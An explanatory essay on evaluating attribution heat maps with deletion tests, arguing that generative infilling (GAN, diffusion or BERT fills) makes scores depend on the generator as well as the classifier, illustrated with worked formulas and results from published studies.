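# Do Infilled Deletion Tests Measure the Classifier or the Generator?

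## Deletion tests and how the removed part is filled

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and gives each class on a fixed list a score, usually a probability. Most classifiers are now neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a single prediction off those numbers. Attribution methods partly address this problem by giving each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a time step) a number for its importance to the classifier's output. Researchers usually draw these numbers as a heat map over the input. A deletion test checks the heat map by removing the parts with the highest numbers and recording how far the classifier's score falls.

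Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a case where ResNet50, a common image classifier, detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. Their heat map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training photographs included few black sheep. This explanation is useful if it is true of the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. A heat map can be plausible without being faithful. Asking people which map looks right measures only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues make a similar point with a picture of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a map that highlights the road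 is correct, but it would score poorly against a hand-drawn box around the car.

There is also no ground truth for which parts of an input matter to the model. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, a researcher who already knew this would have no reason to estimate it. Testers therefore change the input and measure how the classifier's output changes.

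### The test, step by step

A deletion test might start with a photograph that a classifier labels "goldfish" with a score of 0.9. The tester ranks the pixels by the importance that the heat map gives them, removes the top slice, fills the gap with something else and runs the classifier again. The tester repeats this with larger and larger slices until no original pixel remains. The deletion curve plots the score against the fraction of pixels removed. The result of the test is the area under this curve, and a lower area is a better result for the heat map.

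Suppose a tester removes pixels in steps of 25%, in the order given by map A, and the classifier's score goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area under the score curve is about 0.21. With map B, the score goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the area is about 0.51. Map A has the smaller area because the pixels it ranked highest were the ones whose removal lowered the score most, as a faithful map's should be.

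Petsiuk and colleagues defined this version. In an earlier one, described in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) removed image regions in the order "most relevant first". They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, stopped after 100 squares (15.7% of the image) and repeated each run ten times to even out the randomness. They reported the area over the curve, so higher is better in their results, which matters when comparing papers.

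A retention test runs the other way. The tester keeps the parts that the map ranks as important, replaces the rest, and records how much of the score survives. For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of language datasets with human-marked evidence, set out both tests as differences, where f(x) is the classifier's score for its predicted class on the input x:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the important parts)
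- sufficiency = f(x) − f(the important parts alone)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure a drop in the score. Comprehensiveness is a deletion test, so a large drop is good, while sufficiency is a retention test, so a small drop is good. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages sufficiency over runs that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and comprehensiveness over runs that keep between 50% and 95%. Petsiuk and colleagues use a test related to retention, called insertion, which starts from a blank or blurred canvas and adds the pixels back in order of importance.

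Both tests rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it. If two words carry the same evidence, deleting only one of them may leave the score unchanged.

### Fixed values and the objection to them

An image classifier needs a full grid of pixels, so the tester has to replace the removed part with something. The removal rule determines the replacement. With text, the tester can shorten the sentence, but many researchers insert a placeholder instead. This choice is part of what the test measures because, as Hase and colleagues point out, a feature is important only in comparison with another input where it has a different value.

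The simplest rule is fixed-value masking, which inserts a constant, such as black, grey, zero, or an "unknown" token in text. It takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it has two faults, which *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes.

One problem is that the constant used to fill the removed part may itself be evidence. Zhu and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates black cats from white cats. Blacking out a black cat's fur would not remove the black and might add more, so the score for "black cat" could hold steady or even rise although the most important pixels are gone. Petsiuk and colleagues met a milder form of this problem in their insertion test, where an oval patch on a plain canvas can be classified as "balloon". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem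 goes beyond colour, using an example model that takes a person's gender as an input. If male is coded as 0, replacing the input with zero changes nothing for a man, and his gender gets an attribution of 0. If male is coded as 1, the same man's gender gets an attribution of −10 from a model that behaves identically, because zero no longer means male.

The other fault is that the altered image is out of distribution. A classifier's output may be erratic on inputs very different from those it learned from. No real photograph has half its area blacked out, so the score on such an image may fall because the image is strange, whether or not the missing half mattered. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier assigned "freight car" a probability of 0.832 on an ordinary photograph. A grey patch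 over part of the car reduced this to 0.391. Greying out patches of the background, with the car still in view, reduced it to 0.003. Some of that fall could be real reliance on the background, but it is hard to believe that the car itself counts for so little.

Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their classifier was right on 76.68% of clean images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and much of the original classifier's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

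Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial problem with sixteen inputs, only four of which carried information, and ranked the inputs exactly backwards. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the classifier, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until all the useless inputs had been removed. Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), retrains the classifier at every level of removal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests but notes that the computation required has kept it to small scale. Another drawback, which Hooker and colleagues concede, is that the retrained classifier is not the one the heat map was meant to explain.

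Hase and colleagues think that the usual wording of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for a particular trained classifier, it is clear why the score dropped, since the tester replaced some features and the output changed. They object instead to where that output comes from. Suppose a classifier is trained on single words to tell positive from negative, and a tester replaces the word with a mask token. Every test input is now the same token, which never appeared in training, so the classifier's score depends on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. People who read a heat map expect to learn what the classifier took from its data, and they can't learn that from this score. I think this argument gives a better reason to distrust fixed-value masking than the usual objection does.

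### Filling the gap from the context

Hase and colleagues' proposed solution is to show the classifier masked inputs during training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. This doesn't help with a classifier already in use. Conditional infilling changes the replacement instead of the classifier. A separate generative model, the generator, draws new content to fit the retained part of the input. Chen and colleagues contrast this with marginal sampling, which draws the replacement without regard to the retained part.

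Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, brought generative infilling to heat maps of images. They argued that filling a gap with blur or random colours tests how a classifier responds to images outside its training data, and ignores what the surrounding pixels imply about the gap. They looked instead for the region that would most change the output if plausible alternatives replaced it. They credit Zintgraf and colleagues (2017) with an earlier method that treated pixels as unobserved and averaged over what they might have been, working through the image patch by patch. To this they added a strong generator that could fill scattered regions together.

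They tried two learned methods of filling the gap. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds a full image from it. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. One fills the gap, and the other learns to distinguish filled images from real ones. The first network is trained to produce fills that the second classifies as real.

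Chang and colleagues also used infilling in the deletion test. On 1,533 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, they removed pixels in order of importance, filled the gaps with the GAN, and counted how many pixels they had to remove to lower the score by a given amount. They had to remove fewer pixels when the heat maps were made with the VAE or the GAN than when they were made with blur or noise. They acknowledge that a map made with the GAN may have an advantage when the same GAN is used in the test, though maps made with their other context-based fills also beat those made with simpler fills. They add that the method can be only as good as the generator's model of images.

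Agarwal and Nguyen took up the same GAN inpainter and built it into three existing attribution methods. To see whether it removes evidence at all, they cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and ran a classifier on the results:

| What fills the bird's outline | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| the original bird | 92.3% |
| blur | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
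| inpainted background | 8.9% |
| random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting is more thorough than blur or grey here but less thorough than noise, so a realistic fill is not necessarily the most thorough one. The set-up also favours inpainting, because the mask follows the outline of the whole bird. In their freight car photograph, where a patch hid only part of the car, the inpainter filled in the hidden part.

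*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) takes the corresponding approach for text. In its example, a classifier rates the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, as if the comma carried sentiment. The generator is BERT, a masked language model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. For any gap, it gives a probability to each of some 30,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues run the classifier with each likely token in the gap and average the results, weighted by BERT's probabilities. Replacing the comma with "not" would lower the positive score to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average.

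They call this input marginalization. They also built a deletion test based on it, which replaces the removed words with words sampled from BERT. The test stops once 20% of the words have been removed, because BERT was trained with only part of each sentence hidden and gets worse as more words are hidden.

The newest generators in this work are diffusion models. A diffusion inpainter fills the gap with random noise, then removes the noise in many small steps, holding the retained pixels fixed, until the whole image looks natural. Zhu and colleagues use one for their deletion tests and add a term that steers the fill away from the predicted class, because they think earlier infilling may insert evidence for the class being tested.

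*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which the language model restores the deleted word. A classifier has to judge whether "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" contradicts "A group of people prepare cars for racing", and a tester deletes "hot". BERT sees "air balloons" after the gap and gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the classifier almost always receives the original sentence and returns the original score. In an ordinary deletion test, an unchanged score is taken as a sign that the word was unimportant. Here the score is unchanged because the language model put "hot" back, so it doesn't show whether the word mattered to the classifier.

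## How the classifier and the generator each enter the score

When BERT put "hot" back in front of "air balloons", the classifier's score hardly moved. A short formula shows when this happens and how large an effect the infilling can hide.

Let S be the removed part of an input x and R the retained part, with x_S and x_R for their contents. The generator G sees x_R and draws a fill z for the gap, and the classifier f scores the filled input (x_R, z). The infilled deletion score is

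D = f(x) − E[f(x_R, z)], with z drawn from G given x_R.

E is the average over all the fills that G might draw, weighted by their probability. If the classifier gives the original input 0.9 and the filled inputs 0.3 on average, D is 0.6. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applies a closely related score to a seal detector. It subtracts the detector's confidence after inpainting from its confidence before, and averages the difference over images.

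The formula also covers the other removal rules. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write them all as an average over a distribution of replacement values. Marginal sampling uses a distribution that doesn't depend on x_R, and fixed-value masking puts all the probability on one constant.

### An average of classifier differences

Since f(x) is the same for every fill, it can go inside the average:

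D = Σ G(z | x_R) · [f(x) − f(x_R, z)], summing over the possible fills z.

Each bracket is the change in the output of the classifier f when one particular fill replaces the original content. The generator G does not affect these changes, but it sets the weight each one gets in D. D therefore always lies between the smallest and the largest bracket, and G determines where.

The comma in Kim and colleagues' example shows how much the generator's probabilities affect the score. Replacing the comma with "not" cuts the positive score by 0.522, but BERT gives "not" such a low probability that this fill adds only about 0.001 to D. With the same classifier and sentence, a language model that gave "not" a probability of 0.2 would make it add about 0.104.

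If the classifier f ignores everything in S, every bracket is zero, and D is zero whatever the generator does. A nonzero D therefore means that f responds to some change in S. But D can also be near zero when f does respond to changes in S, because G may give almost no weight to the fills that would change the output.

The classifier's behaviour on inputs that G never produces has no effect on D. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that two classifiers get the same score if they agree on the original input and on every filled input, however much they differ elsewhere. This insensitivity is the appeal of infilling over fixed-value masking, but it also means that D can't detect differences between classifiers that appear only on inputs the generator doesn't produce.

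### The chance of getting the original back

With words or other discrete inputs, one of the possible fills is the original content itself. Its bracket is f(x) − f(x), which is zero. Let r be the probability that G returns the original content, and let d be the mean drop over the fills that differ from it, still weighted by their probabilities under G. Then

D = r · 0 + (1 − r) · d = (1 − r) · d.

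If r = 1, D is zero for every classifier, even one with random weights. Pham and colleagues came very close to this case. They randomised their classifier three times, and the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time.

The classifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so d can't exceed 1 and D can't exceed 1 − r. For "hot", with r = 0.9997, the largest possible D is 0.0003. Pham and colleagues use the same reasoning when they say that a probability of 0.81 for the original word limits its attribution to 0.19.

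That ceiling applies to differences between probabilities. Input marginalization uses differences in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which magnify small changes in probability near 1. Suppose f(x) is 0.999, r is 0.9 and every other fill brings the score to 0. D is then about 0.1 in probability, but the base-2 log-odds fall from about 10.0 to 3.2. So a limit of 0.19 gives little information about the size of a log-odds attribution. When r = 1, the difference is zero on both scales.

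The generator G affects d as well as r, so d does not measure the classifier alone. Suppose a review calls a film "great", and two generators each return "great" half the time. Otherwise, one proposes mostly "good" and "fine", while the other proposes "dull" and "poor". They will give very different values of d for the same classifier. Reporting d instead of D would therefore remove r from the score but not the generator's influence. Pham and colleagues consider leaving the original word out of the average, but object that the remaining words may be so improbable that the filled text is out of distribution again.

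Counting only exact returns also understates the problem, even in text. If the generator replaces "great" in a review with "fantastic", the replacement doesn't count toward r, although the classifier receives much the same evidence.

### An example with two variables

Suppose an input consists of two variables, X1 and X2. Each is 0 or 1 equally often, and the two are equal in 95% of inputs. The classifier returns X1 and never reads X2. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) formally defines an unread variable like X2 as one for which changing it alone never changes the output.

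The input is (1, 1), so f(x) = 1. A faithful map ranks X1 first. What happens when a tester deletes X1 depends on the removal rule:

- A zero mask sets X1 to 0, and the score falls by 1.
- Marginal sampling sets X1 to 1 half the time, and the score falls by 0.5 on average.
- Conditional infilling sees that X2 is 1 and sets X1 to 1 in 95% of fills, so the score falls by 0.05.

The only alternative to X1 = 1 is X1 = 0, so d is 1 wherever the formula applies. The classifier relies completely on X1 in all three cases, and the scores differ only because r is 0 for the zero mask, 0.5 for marginal sampling and 0.95 for conditional infilling.

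The zero mask does well here partly by luck. On the input (0, 0), it would change nothing, just as a black mask would leave a black cat's fur unchanged.

The tester then deletes the other variable too. With no variables left to condition on, even the conditional generator draws X1 as 1 only half the time, so the score falls to 0.5. The table gives the areas under the deletion curves, computed with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the average of neighbouring scores by the step width. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same rule for its deletion areas but removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher area is better there.

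| Removal rule | Score after deleting X1 | Score after deleting both | Area with X1 first (right) | Area with X2 first (wrong) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mask | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Conditional infilling | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.025 |

A lower area is better, and the right ordering still has the lower area under each rule. But the gap between the two orderings under conditional infilling is a tenth of the gap under marginal sampling and a twentieth of the gap under the zero mask. Both curves start at 1 and end at the same score, because the same variables are missing by then. They differ only at the midpoint, where the generator raises the right ordering's score from 0 under the zero mask to 0.95.

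A gap this small is also hard to measure. If a tester draws ten fills after deleting X1, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are 1, in which case the two orderings tie exactly. If the generator always inserts its most likely value, which is 1, the orderings always tie. Pham and colleagues use this kind of fill in their version of the BERT deletion test, replacing each removed word with BERT's top suggestion.

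### Missed evidence and misplaced credit

The example contains two errors. The first is missed evidence, because deleting X1 lowers the score by only 0.05 even though the classifier f uses nothing else. The second is misplaced credit, because deleting X2 next lowers the score by a further 0.45, from 0.95 to 0.5, even though f never reads X2.

X2 gets misplaced credit only when X1 is already missing. The generator then relies on X2 to fill in X1, so deleting X2 makes its prediction of X1 worse. The drop of 0.45 measures how useful X2 is to the generator. If the tester deletes X2 alone, X1 is still in place and the classifier's output doesn't change, but most steps of a deletion test happen with other parts already missing.

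Because of these two errors, the score barely moves when the tester deletes the variable that matters, but it falls sharply when the tester deletes the irrelevant variable, X2. Someone reading the curve step by step would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies mainly on X2.

Retention tests can also misplace credit. If the tester keeps only X2 and infills X1, the average score is 0.95. The sufficiency drop is 0.05, so X2 looks like nearly all the classifier needs. The score would be 0.5 if X1 were sampled from its marginal distribution, and 0 if X1 were masked with zero. The 0.95 therefore means that X2 is enough for the generator and the classifier working together.

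Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use almost the same example, except that their two variables always agree. They calculate Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the score over every order in which the features could become available. On the input (1, 1), conditional averaging gives X1 and X2 0.25 each, even though the classifier doesn't read X2, while marginal averaging gives X2 zero. If the variables agree 95% of the time, conditional averaging gives 0.275 to X1 and 0.225 to X2, so loosening the link a little lowers X2's value only slightly.

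*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) proves that a feature the model does not use always gets zero attribution under marginal sampling, whatever the correlations in the data. Under conditional averaging, the proof also requires the feature to be independent of the others, which is rarely true of words in a sentence or pixels in a photograph.

Chen and colleagues describe how this could happen with a model that uses body mass index (BMI) but not weight. When BMI is missing and weight is known, the generator produces only BMI values that fit the weight, so knowing the weight shifts the model's average output even though weight is not an input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found a similar effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to train a linear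 model that predicts death within five years. The model did not use BMI, but conditional Shapley values still gave BMI importance, while marginal ones gave it none. They consider this effect useful because it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its makers excluded. Researchers disagree about which kind of average an explanation should use, but a deletion test is meant to show which inputs the classifier itself uses.

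A further experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that the score may reveal little about which features a classifier uses. They built two classifiers on data in which the first two features were always identical. One gave the first feature a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 0, and the other did the opposite. With conditional removal, the two classifiers received almost the same attributions. With constants or marginal sampling, the attributions could differ widely. The same thing happens in the two-variable example if we compare the original classifier with one that uses only X2. Deleting X1 from (1, 1) lowers the original classifier's output by 0.05 and leaves the other's unchanged, so their scores differ by only 0.05 even though they have no input in common. With a zero mask, the scores differ by 1.

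### Strong dependence and a wrong generator

So far the generator has matched the data exactly. X1 is 1 in 95% of the cases where X2 = 1, and G draws it at that rate. X1 scores low because the variables are dependent, so a better generator can't raise its score. Pham and colleagues make the same point about text, where highly predictable words would score near zero even with a perfect masked language model.

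Real generators add errors. Suppose G draws X1 = 1 with a probability of only 0.6 when X2 is 1. D for X1 rises from 0.05 to 0.4, although neither the classifier nor the data has changed. The area for the right ordering becomes 0.675, against 0.875 for the wrong one, so the gap widens from 0.025 to 0.2. The less accurate generator makes the better test here because it restores the evidence less often. A test can therefore separate good maps from bad ones even when its generator is inaccurate.

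A wrong generator can move the score only by a limited amount. Let P be the true distribution of the missing content given x_R. The total variation distance between G and P, written TV(G, P), is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each fill. It is 0 when they agree everywhere and 1 when they share no fills. In the example, it is ½ · (|0.6 − 0.95| + |0.4 − 0.05|) = 0.35.

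A step in a proof by Lin and colleagues shows that swapping one fill distribution for another changes the average output by at most 2B · TV, where B is the largest absolute value the output can take. They use it to compare the fills for two slightly different inputs, but it applies equally to G and P. For a score between 0 and 1, B is 1 and the bound is 2 · TV. A small adjustment halves it. Subtracting ½ from every score leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged, and no score is then larger than ½ in absolute value. So

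|D under G − D under P| ≤ TV(G, P).

In the example the error is 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, the largest the bound allows. The error is usually smaller, because the generator's mistakes affect D only where the classifier gives different fills different scores. If the classifier ignored X1, D would be correct with any generator.

Drawing more fills doesn't remove this error. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) bounds the expected error of an average over K fills by √(π/2K) plus a term for the generator's own inaccuracy. The sampling term falls from about 0.125 at 100 fills to 0.0125 at 10,000, but the generator's term does not change. With a G that draws X1 = 1 at a rate of 0.6, extra fills bring the estimate closer to 0.4, not to 0.05. Lu and colleagues also assume that their generator's probabilities are close to the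 true ones everywhere, because networks of its kind can approximate very general functions, but this doesn't show that a particular trained network has learned the right probabilities.

The probabilities are difficult to check. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework for methods of this kind, notes that an optimally trained generator draws from the true conditional distribution, and that modelling this distribution accurately is the main difficulty. With two binary variables, a tester can count how often X1 is 1 among the inputs where X2 is 1. This doesn't work with photographs, because practically no two share the same retained pixels.

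Looking at the fills doesn't show whether the generator is accurate either, because it can produce a believable fill every time and still get the frequencies wrong. In the two-variable example, both possible fills occur in real data, so a G that draws 1 at a rate of 0.6 never produces anything that looks wrong. In the seal study, Stable Diffusion was chosen over three other inpainters by visual review, because its fills were the most reliable and plausible.

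Another check is to repeat the test with a different generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and image-describing models respond when an object disappears from a scene, acknowledges that part of the measured change may come from the inpainter. Its main findings held when a GAN-based inpainter replaced the diffusion one. This agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one inpainter explains the findings, but two good generators would both return X1 = 1 about 95% of the time. The paper also warns that its diffusion model may alter the picture outside the mask. In that case x_R has changed too, and D counts the effects of changes elsewhere as effects of S.

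### Images rarely return exactly

In the formula D = (1 − r) · d, r is the probability of getting the original content back. For a continuous quantity, the probability of any exact value is normally zero. Digital images have a finite number of colour levels, but a patch of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. An inpainter could paint the same goldfish back every time with slightly different shading, and r would still be practically zero. D would then be practically equal to d, even though the fish had returned.

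For images, r has to become the probability that a fill counts as a reconstruction under some chosen rule. The reconstructions no longer cause a drop of exactly zero, so they need a term of their own:

D = r · d₀ + (1 − r) · d,

where d₀ is the mean drop over the fills that count as reconstructions and d is the mean drop over the rest. Suppose that 70% of the fills contain a goldfish and lower the score by 0.02 on average, while the other 30% contain no fish and lower it by 0.8. D is then 0.014 + 0.24, or about 0.25. A tester who saw only the 0.25 might think the fish mattered little, although the score falls by 0.8 when the fish is really gone.

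One possible rule counts a fill as a reconstruction if it lies within a distance ε of the original. Lin and colleagues assume that the classifier's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Under that assumption, the rule keeps d₀ between −Lε and Lε. For a deep image network, L may be so large that this bound guarantees very little.

The choice of distance can also change which generator appears to reconstruct best. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) compares ways of refilling masked parts of medical images. By mean squared error, where lower is closer, two diffusion models scored 912 and 880, and an older method, Telea, scored 1,003. By SSIM, a measure of structural similarity where higher is closer, Telea scored 0.96 and both diffusion models scored 0.83. The squared errors varied so much between images that their order means little, but Telea's lead in SSIM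 is clear.

Neither measure tests whether the fill contains the same kind of evidence. A fill showing a different goldfish, facing the other way, differs greatly from the original pixel by pixel but may support the class "goldfish" just as well. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses two measures that come closer to testing this. LPIPS compares a trained network's responses to the two patches, and CLIP-I scores how well an inserted object matches the identity and structure of a reference object. Both rely on another trained model, which can also make mistakes.

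Counting a fill as a reconstruction whenever f gives it about the same score as the original would defeat the purpose. The score also stays the same when the removed part never affected it, so every unimportant region would count as reconstructed. A person or another model has to judge whether the goldfish is back without using the classifier under test.

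## Language models that restore the deleted word

With text, a tester can count how often the model restores the exact word that was deleted. Pham and colleagues did this for input marginalization, Kim and colleagues' BERT-based method. On two of the three datasets Pham and colleagues used, BERT's first suggestion was the deleted word more than half the time.

### Input marginalization step by step

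The method scores one word at a time:

1. Replace the word with BERT's mask token and leave the rest of the text alone.
2. Run BERT, which gives a probability to each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
3. Keep only the tokens with a probability above 0.00001, which leaves 791 candidates on average.
4. Put each candidate into the gap and record the classifier's score for the class in question.
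5. Average these scores, weighted by BERT's probabilities, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.
6. Convert the original score and the average to base-2 log-odds, and subtract the second from the first.

The cut in step 3 saves computation and hardly changes the result. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9999 with the full sum. Pham and colleagues keep only BERT's top ten candidates, which account for between 81% and 92% of the probability, depending on the dataset. Their version gets results similar to the original method's in deletion tests, but the two methods' scores for individual words have a correlation of only 0.72, so their findings apply to a close variant of the original method.

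One of their examples is a sentence from a film review that calls a small film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". The classifier correctly rates it positive. When the mask covers "stepping", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.9793, "rolling" 0.0050 and "casting" 0.0021. Suppose the classifier gives the original sentence 0.99 and gives it 0.90 with any other word in the gap. The weighted average is then

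0.9793 × 0.99 + 0.0207 × 0.90 ≈ 0.988.

The score falls from 6.63 to 6.38 in log-odds, so "stepping" gets an attribution of 0.25. If BERT never restored the original word, the log-odds would fall to 3.17 and the attribution would be 3.46. Nearly all of the effect disappears because BERT puts "stepping" back. The same happens to "stone", which BERT gives a probability of 0.9760.

The "hot air balloons" sentence has three such words in a row. With the other two words in place, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.9877 and "balloons" 0.9628. The largest possible drops in the classifier's probability are therefore 0.0123 for "air" and 0.0372 for "balloons". The second most likely word in place of "balloons" is "balloon", at 0.0282, which leaves less than 1% of the probability for all other words.

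Each word scores near zero because BERT can predict it from its neighbours. If a tester removed the whole phrase, the remaining text would indicate only that people were preparing something for takeoff. Pham and colleagues suggest that the method may work better on phrases for a related reason, which is that deleting several neighbouring words affects the classifier more. Kim and colleagues already describe how to handle two gaps by multiplying BERT's probability for one word, with both gaps open, by its probability for the other word once the first gap is filled.

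### How often BERT returns the original word

To find out how common such words are, Pham and colleagues masked single words in three datasets, SST, e-SNLI and MultiRC, and looked at BERT's top suggestion for each. SST contains sentences from film reviews. Each e-SNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. MultiRC is a reading test with a paragraph, a question and a proposed answer.

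| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 20 | 24 | 299 |
| Top suggestion is the original word | 48.94% | 59.43% | 64.78% |
| Same, for words that people marked as important | 41.25% | 42.74% | 68.55% |
| Mean probability of the original word when it is the top suggestion | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Longer texts give BERT more context, which is consistent with the rising rates. In the two datasets with short texts, the words people marked as important are harder to predict than the rest, but BERT still restores about 40% of them. The higher figure for MultiRC is less informative because its annotators marked whole sentences, including the ordinary words in them.

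The probabilities in the last row cover only the words that BERT guessed correctly, so they are not the average chance of restoring the original word. Multiplying them by the rates in the second row gives a minimum for that average of about 0.40 on SST, 0.48 on e-SNLI and 0.55 on MultiRC. The true averages are higher because BERT also gives the original word some probability when its top guess is a different word. On average, at least two-fifths of the weight goes to an unchanged text.

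Attribution scores on MultiRC are correspondingly smaller, averaging 0.02 in absolute size, against 0.09 for plain deletion, which leaves the word out. On SST the figures are 0.17 and 0.22, and on e-SNLI both are 0.15. With infilling, the MultiRC heat maps recover only 6% of the words that people marked as important, compared with 29% for plain deletion. Agreement with people measures plausibility, so this doesn't prove that the words the heat maps miss mattered to the classifier. But the largest loss occurs on the dataset where BERT restores deleted words most often.

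### Randomizing the classifier

A low score for "hot" could also be correct if the classifier ignores the word. To distinguish the two explanations, Pham and colleagues used a check that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018 for heat maps of images. They randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer and recomputed the attributions. BERT and the text stayed the same, so any change in a word's score had to come from the classifier. If a word's score stays near zero regardless of the classifier's weights, the generator is responsible for that score.

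BERT almost always restores "hot" when it is deleted, so no change to the classifier's weights could move the word's score by more than 0.0006 in probability terms, a limit that does not apply to plain deletion.

Across whole datasets the contrast is milder. With three classifiers for each dataset, the results were:

| | Plain deletion | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2: words whose attribution changed sign | 71.41% | 62.27% |
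| e-SNLI: words whose attribution changed sign | 56.07% | 49.57% |
| SST-2: average change in size | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| e-SNLI: average change in size | 0.26 | 0.16 |

SST-2 is a version of SST with only two labels, positive and negative. Input marginalization reacts less to the new weights in all four comparisons, but it does react. The percentages of sign changes vary a lot, with spreads of 17 to 22 points, and they are a poor measure of the problem. A word that moves from 0.001 to −0.001 counts as a sign change although its score stays near zero. Chance also makes the absolute percentages hard to interpret. If the old and new signs were unrelated, about half would change, and a random layer that happens to reverse the classifier's preferences would flip most of them.

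The changes in size are more informative. They are smaller for input marginalization, which on SST may be partly because its scores are smaller to begin with. That can't be the reason on e-SNLI, where the two methods' scores have the same average size and input marginalization's scores still change much less.

The test has two other limits. First, only the last layer was random, so the rest of the classifier still produced the features it had learned for the task. A fully random classifier would be a stricter check. Second, the classifiers were fine-tuned versions of BERT, the same model that supplied the fills. If BERT can infer "hot" from "air balloons", a classifier built on BERT may also be able to, and may hardly need the word. The near-zero score for "hot" might then be right for the trained classifier, even though the method would have produced it anyway.

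Kim and colleagues in effect ran the opposite experiment, keeping the classifier and changing the generator. With standard BERT as the generator, "film" and "movie", two words that shouldn't matter much to a review's sentiment, scored 0.256 and 0.631. After they trained the generator further on film reviews, for two passes through the data, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321, though the classifier was unchanged. They see this as an improvement due to better language modelling, and the new scores do look more sensible. Restoration would explain the fall equally well, because a generator trained on film reviews is more likely to put "film" back. The scores would then fall even if the classifier relied on the word.

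### The case for likely replacements

In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) proposed almost the same method a few months before Kim and colleagues, but used differences in probability instead of log-odds. They consider a classifier that treats broken grammar as a negative sign. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive. If a tester deletes "masterpiece", the classifier may call the remaining "It's a" negative merely because the sentence is broken. Deleting other words from a positive sentence could have the same effect, while deleting words from a negative sentence would change little. The heat map would then show the classifier's reaction to bad grammar. Replacing "masterpiece" with likely words such as "classic" and "failure" keeps the grammar intact.

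Their main example shows that infilling can also find evidence that deletion misses. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, correctly rates the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Of the seven methods they tested, only their two infilling methods gave "forced" a high score. When "forced" is deleted, "condescending" keeps the rating negative, but BERT often fills the gap with a pleasant word. RoBERTa's score for "negative" is below 0.001 when that word is "warm", "nice" or "beautiful", and stays at about 1 when it is "cold" or "old".

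This result shows that the classifier responds to the word in that position. But the size of the score depends on how often BERT fills the gap with "warm" and how often with "cold". "Forced" scores highly here partly because BERT adds praise that wasn't in the review.

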